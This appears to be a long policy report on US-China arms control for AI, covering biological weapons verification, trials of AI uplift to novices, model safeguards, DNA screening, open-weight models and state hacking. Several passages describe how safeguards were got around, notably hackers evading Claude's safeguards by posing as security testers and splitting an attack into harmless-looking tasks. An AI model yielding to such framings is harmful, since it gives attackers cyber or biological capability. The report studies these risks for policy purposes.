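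Most of these tools would use information that governments already publish or could share at little risk. That makes them easy to accept, but also limits what they can find. An AI system could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, and might detect an undeclared laboratory, but it could not determine what scientists were growing inside a closed military institute. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that AI could improve trust by helping members interpret information, but cannot create a verification system that they have not agreed to.

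The treaty's members are now trying to agree on when and how to discuss verification. A working group set up in 2022 must make recommendations to a conference in 2027. By February 2026 all of the group's members had accepted that the conference should create another group, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its task. The United States wanted it to deal only with the duties to destroy existing biological weapons and not to have any. Other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including the promise to help each other use biology for peaceful purposes.

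At the August session, the United States questioned a reference to "legally-binding" verification measures, although its president had offered to lead on enforcement. It also wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, principles for scientists' conduct that Chinese and American institutions had helped to write. China would go no further than letting the text "acknowledge" them. Russia and Iran had raised objections in several recent sessions. Developing countries complained that export controls and sanctions keep peaceful technology from them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) called this issue deeply contested.

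Even so, delegates had informally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of August. The final week of talks opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to reach consensus and warned that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible. Every member has to accept the report. If they all do, they will hold more talks on verification after 2027, and inspections will still be years away.

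### Could AI make the weapons more attractive?

Judging by Nixon's review, AI would weaken the renunciation if it made biological weapons more dependable in battle, or useful for something that nuclear weapons cannot do.

#### More precise weapons

A commander might want an agent that quickly made enemy soldiers ill, did not spread beyond them and spared troops who had received a secret vaccine. AI models trained on biological data could in principle help scientists design germs with chosen properties. The chairman of the Geneva talks told delegates in August 2026 that researchers had already used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

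Designing a virus that works in a laboratory is very different from making a dependable weapon. A contagious germ keeps evolving after release, so it may lose the properties its designers gave it. It would also be hard to target one ethnic group, because most human genetic variation occurs within populations rather than between them. An army would want to test a weapon before relying on it, and large tests are hard to hide. Drones and guided missiles now let armies hit chosen targets much better than they could in 1969. Biological weapons would have to improve a great deal to be worth the political damage.

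Attacks on individuals are an exception, because they need neither large stocks nor good weather. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a pellet of ricin, a toxin the Convention covers. More recently, according to *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano 2026), European governments told the Munich Security Conference that someone had used epibatidine, a poison originally found in frogs. A state can use toxins this way without wanting a weapon that could start an epidemic.

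#### Weapons that are harder to trace

A nuclear threat deters a biological attack only if the victim can work out who was responsible. AI might help an attacker design a germ that looks natural or seems to come from another country's laboratory. Investigators already struggle to trace a germ's source. Governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. After someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, the FBI took about seven years to name its suspect, a scientist at Fort Detrick, and a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence could not prove the case on its own.

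AI could also help hide the programme itself. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warned in December 2025 that AI tools proposed for checking compliance could also help states evade or exploit the system. A government might use them to produce convincing records of vaccine research that never took place.

Investigators can use AI too, for example to compare an engineered germ with the known work of different laboratories. They can also look for the people, money and buildings that a weapons programme needs, and someone may defect, as Pasechnik did. Even an attacker who fooled the geneticists could be exposed by spies, or face retaliation from a victim acting on suspicion alone. An anonymous weapon is also a poor tool for blackmail, since the attacker has to reveal itself to make a demand. It would be more useful for sabotage, such as damaging a rival's crops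 in a way that looked like an ordinary outbreak.

#### Weapons without a stockpile

AI might also reduce the need to stockpile biological weapons. A state that could quickly design and produce an agent could keep the designs, the staff and a working vaccine plant, and make weapons only if war came. The State Department already suspects Iran of keeping this sort of option open. The Convention forbids developing weapons as well as storing them, but inspectors would have very little to find in a state that had only prepared to make them.

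Fear could push defensive programmes the same way. A government that expected rivals to use AI-designed pathogens might create some itself to test vaccines. Its rivals would see secret work on new pathogens and could draw the same conclusion Soviet scientists drew about the United States.

The United States and China have nuclear weapons, powerful conventional forces and large populations that a pandemic would harm. Both have reason to share Nixon's fear of handing weaker states a cheap weapon, especially as AI makes the necessary expertise easier to obtain. A weaker state facing a much stronger enemy has more reason to want biological weapons, and AI might help it build them. The renunciation therefore looks firmer between the two leading AI powers than worldwide, although neither can verify that the other is keeping it.

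Even a government that broke the ban would want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, whom it could not deter with nuclear weapons.

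## What would an agreement on AI and biology require?

Governments have already promised not to make biological weapons, so an agreement on AI and biology would mainly target terrorists and other non-state actors. Its value depends on how much AI helps people who could not make such a weapon without it. In trials with models from 2025, AI helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but much less with laboratory work. Newer models may narrow that gap.

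### How much does AI help beginners?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the ordinary internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

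AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. From the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

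Bad advice from the models explains part of this result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required people to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and a method that could work. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

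People who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work, so good advice might not have raised everyone to 41%. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger benefit.

AI helped far more when people could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had taken four of the eight tests without AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three. Models working alone often did better than the participants using them, so the participants were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information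 despite the models' safeguards.

This study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 others with programming experience did the coding tasks. Some had tested language models before, and a few found some of the questions online. But the effect was large. By contrast, an earlier OpenAI trial of the older GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit over the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research.

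Experts disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory skill provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kind of misuse needs only basic skills. The failure of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks in the early 1990s, despite its money and trained scientists, is evidence against that view. More trials would help, but companies release new models faster than researchers can run trials. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new round about every six months, and cautions that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

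### Users who already know some biology

A trained biologist needs less help than a beginner to do harm, but researchers have published much less about how AI affects what trained people can do than about its effect on beginners. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

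Companies now also test whether models can do original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests that OpenAI reported in November. In one, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis; in another, it invents new methods for computational biology; and in the third, it carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. These abilities would matter more to an expert than to a beginner.

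Some of the users who worry AI companies are scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Google described one user who was trying to write a guide to making such a weapon (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Trump-Xi Summit*). Anthropic tried to judge intent from the danger of the work, the credibility of the user's institution and any signs of concealment. In one case the model supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which is how scientists make some vaccines. No filter can reliably separate honest scientists from dishonest ones, because both can ask the same question.

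### How do Chinese and American models compare?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested 18 models in 2025. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that most of them belonged in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release at this level, the middle of its three. Many of the models had extensive knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and inadequate protection against misuse.

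Later assessments suggest that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which was a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

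American models are not secure either. In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 14 American and Chinese models and found widespread ways around the biological safeguards of both hosted and open-weight models.

Refusal rates also reveal little about what a determined user can get from an open-weight model. The American company Reflection released one such model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, but that figure is for the model as published, before any user has retrained it.

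### Why both governments fear terrorists

An engineered virus released in either country could reach the other before anyone recognised the outbreak. COVID-19 first appeared in China and killed more than a million Americans. Neither government could expect to gain from an epidemic it could not keep out of its own territory.

After President Trump met President Xi in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* reports that American and Chinese experts have raised the same concern about AI and biology in unofficial talks, which have gone on for years. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also warns that AI could remove the barriers that have kept nonstate actors from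 causing catastrophic biological harm.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers the idea of an agreement based on this shared fear to be disconnected from reality. Lewis argues that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but does not remove the drawbacks, such as unpredictability, that helped lead Nixon to give them up. Those drawbacks would matter less to a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately or expected to die. Lewis also observes that China seems to believe it can manage AI's risks without pausing development. That belief is an obstacle to a general slowdown, but most precautions against biological misuse don't require one.

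### What would each measure cost?

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats general AI models, biological data, specialised biological tools and DNA manufacture as separate places to prevent misuse. The table compares five measures, and its entries are judgements because nobody has measured these costs for both countries.

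| Measure | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on hosted models | Obstacles for honest biologists, which leading companies already accept | The same, plus the work of strengthening weaker safeguards |
| Testing before release | Short delays | Short delays, and some exposure if foreigners do the testing |
| Limits on biological training data | Slower medical research | Slower medical research, and perhaps less access to foreign data |
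| Screening of DNA orders | Staff, software and some delayed orders | Much the same |
| Conditions on open-weight models | A setback for the government's policy of promoting American open models | A threat to the main strategy of Chinese AI companies |

#### Safeguards on hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can check questions and answers with a separate filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive biology questions. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons.

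These safeguards also block some legitimate research. Companies can reduce this problem by giving approved scientists wider access, and a government can arrange such access for its own laboratories, so the safeguards put it at almost no disadvantage against rival states. The safeguards' main weakness is that an attacker can switch to an open-weight model. If the best open-weight models are several months behind hosted ones, strong safeguards on hosted models delay terrorists' access to a new ability by only about that long.

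#### Testing before release

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them. One way to allow time for testing is to make a model available before publishing its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the British and American testing institutes. They tested hacking, not biology, but a similar interval would also allow a quick biological test, though nothing like the eight-week laboratory trial.

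President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. China already requires companies to test and register models. Each government could therefore add biological tests at home without the other's cooperation. Sharing the tests would be more delicate, because some of the questions and answers are dangerous.

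#### Limits on biological training data

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The makers of Evo 2, an American open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This makes a model less useful for designing weapons, but also for designing vaccines.

Anyone with the weights and enough skill can train the model further on the missing data, much of which is public. Limits on data would work better for data that scientists have not yet published, such as results from experiments on what makes a virus spread more easily. Governments could keep such data off the public internet and let approved researchers use it.

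An agreement on data would run into an existing dispute. China restricts foreign access to Chinese genetic data, and American rules introduced in 2025 block many transfers of Americans' genetic data to China. Both governments value such data for medicine and fear what the other might do with it. China might see a new American limit as another attempt to hold back its scientists, even if the United States imposed it for safety.

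#### Screening of DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A careful supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous germs and toxins, checks the customer's identity, and investigates anything suspicious. These checks protect even against someone using an open-weight model without safeguards, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it.

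Screening DNA orders becomes more important as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from DNA made by a commercial supplier. The supplier may then be the last outsider able to stop an attack.

Screening has unusually broad support. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a public letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Shanghai AI Laboratory cites the letter and also calls for stronger screening. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that institutions receiving federal research money should buy only from suppliers that screen. Gounder nevertheless points to continuing gaps in American screening.

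An agreement between the United States and China would make each country safer than its own screening could, because a customer turned away by a supplier in one country can try a supplier in the other. Common rules would also prevent careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. The rules would require a little money and time, and governments could check compliance partly by placing test orders, without entering weapons laboratories.

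Screening would still miss some threats. Customers can bypass suppliers by making DNA on machines in their own laboratories, and AI can help design dangerous sequences that existing software does not recognise. Suppliers in other countries would have to join, and all suppliers would have to keep their software up to date.

### Why are open-weight models so hard to restrict?

Restricting open-weight models would close the largest gap in these safeguards, but the burden would fall mainly on China. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and Chinese companies use them to get people at home and abroad to rely on their technology. The leading American companies earn most of their money from hosted models, so a rule against publishing powerful weights would not affect their main products and would remove many of their cheapest competitors.

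Beijing would have reason to suspect a commercial motive if Washington pressed it to restrict open models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see such pressure as a "backdoor" way to hold back its AI industry. They advise keeping open models out of talks on reducing risk, and reject any bargain in which China restricts them in return for more powerful American chips.

Such a rule would also contradict American policy. The AI Action Plan says that open models have "geostrategic value" and promises a supportive environment for them, partly because of competition with China. If American companies stopped publishing good open models, more of the world would build on Chinese ones. Reflection presents Beam as an advance for Western open-weight models. Restrictions could also hurt defenders, such as the Hugging Face investigators who turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked their work.

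Milder conditions might be easier to accept. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) proposes that, before publishing a model, developers test how easily users can remove its safeguards. It also proposes obligations for companies that host open models for others, which can block dangerous requests even when the original developer can't. Neither proposal would stop a skilled user with a private computer, but both would make misuse harder for everyone else.

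A government could also forbid publishing a model only if it exceeded a defined level of biological danger. The developer could then remove the dangerous knowledge and publish the model. Developers would give up much less than under a general ban, and China would lose little if its companies could still publish models for writing, programming and most science.

Deciding where to put the limit is difficult. If American officials chose a level that the next Chinese open model was about to reach, China would probably see the rule as an attack on its industry. Lewis complains that China did the reverse in earlier talks on conventional weapons, carefully proposing thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Each government would be more likely to trust a limit that it had applied to its own developers first.

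### Rivalry in biotechnology

Limits on biological design tools would do more economic harm to both countries than safeguards on chatbots would. These tools are AI models that predict the shapes of proteins or design new molecules, and companies use them to develop drugs, crops and industrial chemicals. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* lists growing competition for strategic biotechnology among the challenges that make biological risks harder to manage.

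A commission set up by the US Congress warned in April 2025 that China was quickly becoming dominant in biotechnology, and called for at least $15 billion of new government spending over five years. A government that believes that warning will hesitate to restrict the tools its scientists use, especially if Chinese scientists can keep using similar ones. China has the same reason to hesitate, since it has treated biotechnology as a strategic industry for about twenty years.

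The armed forces also have an interest in AI tools for biology. A tool that designs vaccines quickly could protect soldiers and civilians in an epidemic, so a government would not want its rival to have a better one.

Some developers already keep details of their tools private, partly to protect their business and partly to prevent misuse. Secrecy may become less effective as AI improves. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private would delay a capable attacker only briefly, while honest scientists without the time or money to rebuild it would still lack access.

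Nathan Paxton of the NTI argues that China may feel threatened if the United States denies it an AI technology that could help make weapons, whatever American officials say about their intentions. The US government has restricted Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model related to Fable, to approved American users. This may keep terrorists from getting dangerous help, but it could also encourage the kind of suspicion that Soviet scientists had about American research. Explaining the restriction's purpose and the safeguards that apply to approved users might reduce that suspicion, though it would not remove it.

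### What could both governments accept now?

DNA screening is the strongest candidate for a joint commitment, because the costs are small and similar for both countries and each benefits from the other's effort. The two governments could start by agreeing to require suppliers on their territory to screen orders, check customers and keep records. The governments would not need to agree on which AI models are dangerous. They could also arrange for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers, though they would have to protect the commercial secrets that DNA orders can reveal.

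Testing models before release and putting safeguards on hosted models require less coordination. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend Sheehan's parallel approach for a short list of risks, including help with biological weapons. Officials and technical experts would compare how they assess and reduce these risks. A Chinese institute could tell its American counterpart that a model had failed a biological test without sharing the test. In August 2026, the White House reportedly ordered officials to examine how to counter biological threats from advanced AI, so American agencies have their own reason to want such information.

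Under this approach, the United States and China could each require their own developers to test an open-weight model's biological abilities before publishing it, and to delay publication if the results were alarming. Both countries would keep their open-model industries and decide for themselves what counted as alarming. A common limit that forced China to stop publishing its best models would reopen the rivalry at once, as would an American demand to inspect them before release.

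Broad limits on biological data and design tools would also reopen the rivalry between the two countries, because both want to lead in biotechnology. Narrower rules might still be possible for the small amount of new data most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. But scientists in the two countries would first have to agree on what that data is, and neither government could be sure that the other was withholding it from its military laboratories.

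## Why is cyber offence hardest to limit, and which parts could be?

Many governments openly run hacking units, whereas a government that breaks the ban on biological weapons has to hide it. The United States set up its military Cyber Command in 2010, and China's 2015 military strategy called for faster development of a "cyber force". Governments hack to spy on each other in peacetime, to prepare for war, and to put pressure on other countries without fighting, so one that gave up hacking would lose something it uses every day. It would lose much less by promising to leave certain targets alone or by helping a rival catch criminals.

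### What states use hacking for

#### Espionage

In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers had stolen about 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, including background checks on people with access to secrets. James Clapper, who oversaw the US intelligence agencies, named China as the leading suspect but said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." His own agencies did similar work. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described how the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei.

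The spying has continued. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), and its foreign partners warned that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to networks on several continents. Their activity overlaps with that of Salt Typhoon, a group known for breaking into American phone companies.

China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the precise time that Chinese banks, power companies and phone networks rely on. Six months earlier, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as suspects in attacks on the Asian Winter Games. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, but both countries clearly spy on a large scale, and each would expect to lose by stopping.

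#### Preparation for war

A group called Volt Typhoon worried American officials more, because many of its targets held few secrets. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, American agencies believed by February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis or war. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. They mostly used stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools, which left little malicious software to detect. In one case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

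Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Attacks there could slow American forces on their way to defend Taiwan, and the threat of blackouts in the United States might persuade Washington to stay out of a war. China denies involvement, and a Chinese government agency has said the United States made up Volt Typhoon. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the break-ins to American support for Taiwan.

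The United States also prepares for such attacks. A 2012 presidential directive, which Snowden leaked, told officials to identify foreign targets for possible cyberattacks. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a policy of "defending forward", which includes disrupting hackers on foreign networks before they reach American ones. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump called the report untrue.

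Hackers may need months or years to get into such systems, so they have to break in during peacetime. Western governments say Russia used access of this kind on 24 February 2022. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used.

#### Pressure and money

In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. A denial can be useful even when few people believe it, because it gives the victim a reason not to retaliate. Being able to deny attacks also weakens agreements, since a state that breaks one can deny doing so.

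North Korea hacks largely for money. In 2016 its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending forged payment orders. The FBI also blames North Korea for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not replace that income.

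### Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws

A government could not ban the central skill of hacking without weakening its own defences. Suppose a programmer forgets to make a server check the length of incoming messages. Someone who notices the mistake may be able to send an overlong message that makes the server run their commands. A defender often writes a test attack to prove that the flaw is real before fixing it. An attacker needs much the same test attack but keeps it secret.

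Even releasing a fix can help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack computers that haven't been updated. The WannaCry worm spread among such computers in May 2017. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had used for spying. Microsoft released a fix in March, and in April an unidentified group published the NSA's attack code. WannaCry's makers, whom the United States and Britain identify as North Korean, built that code into the worm, which disrupted English hospitals and reached about 150 countries.

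If two governments agreed to stop AI models from finding flaws, the existing flaws would remain, and hackers could keep using the ones they had already found. Neither government could easily tell whether the other was using a model for attack or defence. This is a large part of why Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons among the technologies that are hardest to limit.

### How AI changed the stakes

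In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign. Claude mapped networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into some, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025).

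The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so people still had to check its results.

#### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. It did not release the model to the public but gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to strengthen their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the members was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

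Anthropic had an obvious reason to refuse, since a model that helps Chinese defenders could also help Chinese hackers. Chinese organisations still benefit when Glasswing members fix software used worldwide. But they get no help with software used mainly in China, and they have reason to fear that American hackers will use Mythos against it. MacCarthy and Schonander think access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they advise against even raising the subject in government talks because it is too sensitive in Washington.

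American officials, for their part, worry that a future Chinese model could match Mythos at cyberattacks, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Suspicion also extends to ordinary products. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model.

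#### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

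Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest.

By making cyberattacks cheaper, AI gives the United States and China a stronger shared interest in stopping criminals. It also makes each country's own hackers more productive, so each would lose more by giving up hacking altogether. AI has therefore strengthened the case for narrow limits but made a general limit even less likely.

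### Did the 2015 accord on commercial spying work?

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the best-known attempt to limit hacking between the two powers on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), each country also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity, and to cooperate in investigating cybercrime from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year, and the governments would set up a hotline.

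The Obama-Xi cyber accord did not restrict most spying. Chinese hackers could steal the design of a fighter jet for the army, but not the design of a solar panel to help a Chinese manufacturer. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) points out that this distinction protected a wide range of spying that the United States wanted to continue. Obama said at the time that the US government did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account the accord did not require the United States to give up any of its spying.

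#### The fall in break-ins

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the most detailed public figures on what happened next. The American security company tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States.

Just over 70 break-ins were active in the peak month. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) dates the peak to September 2013, while FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 in April 2014. The number had fallen to about 10 a month by the start of September 2015, before the presidents met, and to fewer than five by May 2016. Roughly nine-tenths of the fall therefore came before the accord.

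Some American security executives and government advisers nevertheless saw the low numbers as a sign that China was keeping its promise, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported. Other explanations fit the timing better:

- Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and fighting corruption. Some units may have been stealing commercial secrets on the side. An American indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired one army unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes FireEye's report to mean that Xi's reforms were the main cause.
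- The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, shortly before the long decline began. In 2015 it prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.
- The hackers may have become harder to detect. They may also have stopped copying everything they could reach and begun choosing their targets more carefully.
- Some of the work moved elsewhere. The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* cites analysts who thought that commercial spying had passed from the army to China's civilian spy agency. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the security company CrowdStrike also saw a "mission shift" between agencies, but no change in China's intentions.

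Chinese hackers may also have changed targets. Adam Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

FireEye's figures cannot show which explanation matters most, because the company mainly sees its own customers' networks. It found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, which counts against a single order to all of them to stop. American pressure may have helped produce both the fall and the accord. The accord itself probably added little beyond a promise the United States could point to later.

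#### What came later

Even after the accord, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It often could not tell whether the break-ins violated the accord. One group collected files on navigation software. The files could help either an army or a manufacturer, and FireEye did not know who would use them.

The word "knowingly" made a violation even harder to prove, because it gave China a reason to use hackers whose work Beijing could deny. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly limited evidence that China had obviously broken the accord by April of that year.

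The American government took a harsher view. The US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cites security companies that saw Chinese commercial hacking increase from about mid-2017. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10 with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 promise. SecurityWeek reported that Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise to Britain.

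China probably resumed some of the spying it had promised to stop. The trade office was making the case for tariffs, and no court has tested the charges against the two hackers, but private companies and Britain also complained. Worsening trade relations cannot fully explain the increase in spying, because it began about a year before the first tariffs of July 2018.

### What happened to the UN norms?

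In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for harmful hacking, and they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

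Governments endorsed voluntary UN norms on state hacking in December 2015, the same month that hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks followed in 2017, and that year a UN group of government experts failed to agree on how international law applies to hacking. Governments endorsed the norms again in 2021, and in 2025 they agreed to create a permanent UN forum on the subject. The UN has no inspectors to investigate a violation and no automatic penalty for one.

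The norm on infrastructure covers activity that damages infrastructure or interferes with its use, but hackers such as Volt Typhoon can hold access for years without doing either. The norm also applies only to activity that breaks a state's other obligations under international law, so it might not cover a lawful wartime attack on a power station that supplies an enemy base. Nobody can count the attacks that the norms may have prevented, but the norms give victims an agreed standard to cite when they accuse another state. They also led to a directory of government contacts, which began operating in 2024.

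### Which smaller agreements could work?

States find it hardest to agree on limits for the kinds of target they already prepare to attack. The table gives a rough judgement of six possible agreements between the United States and China.

| Agreement | What a state would give up | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Leave power grids alone | Access that its hackers may already hold for use in a war | Poor, except as a promise for peacetime |
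| Stay out of nuclear command systems | Valuable intelligence, and a possible advantage in a war | Limited to a general declaration |
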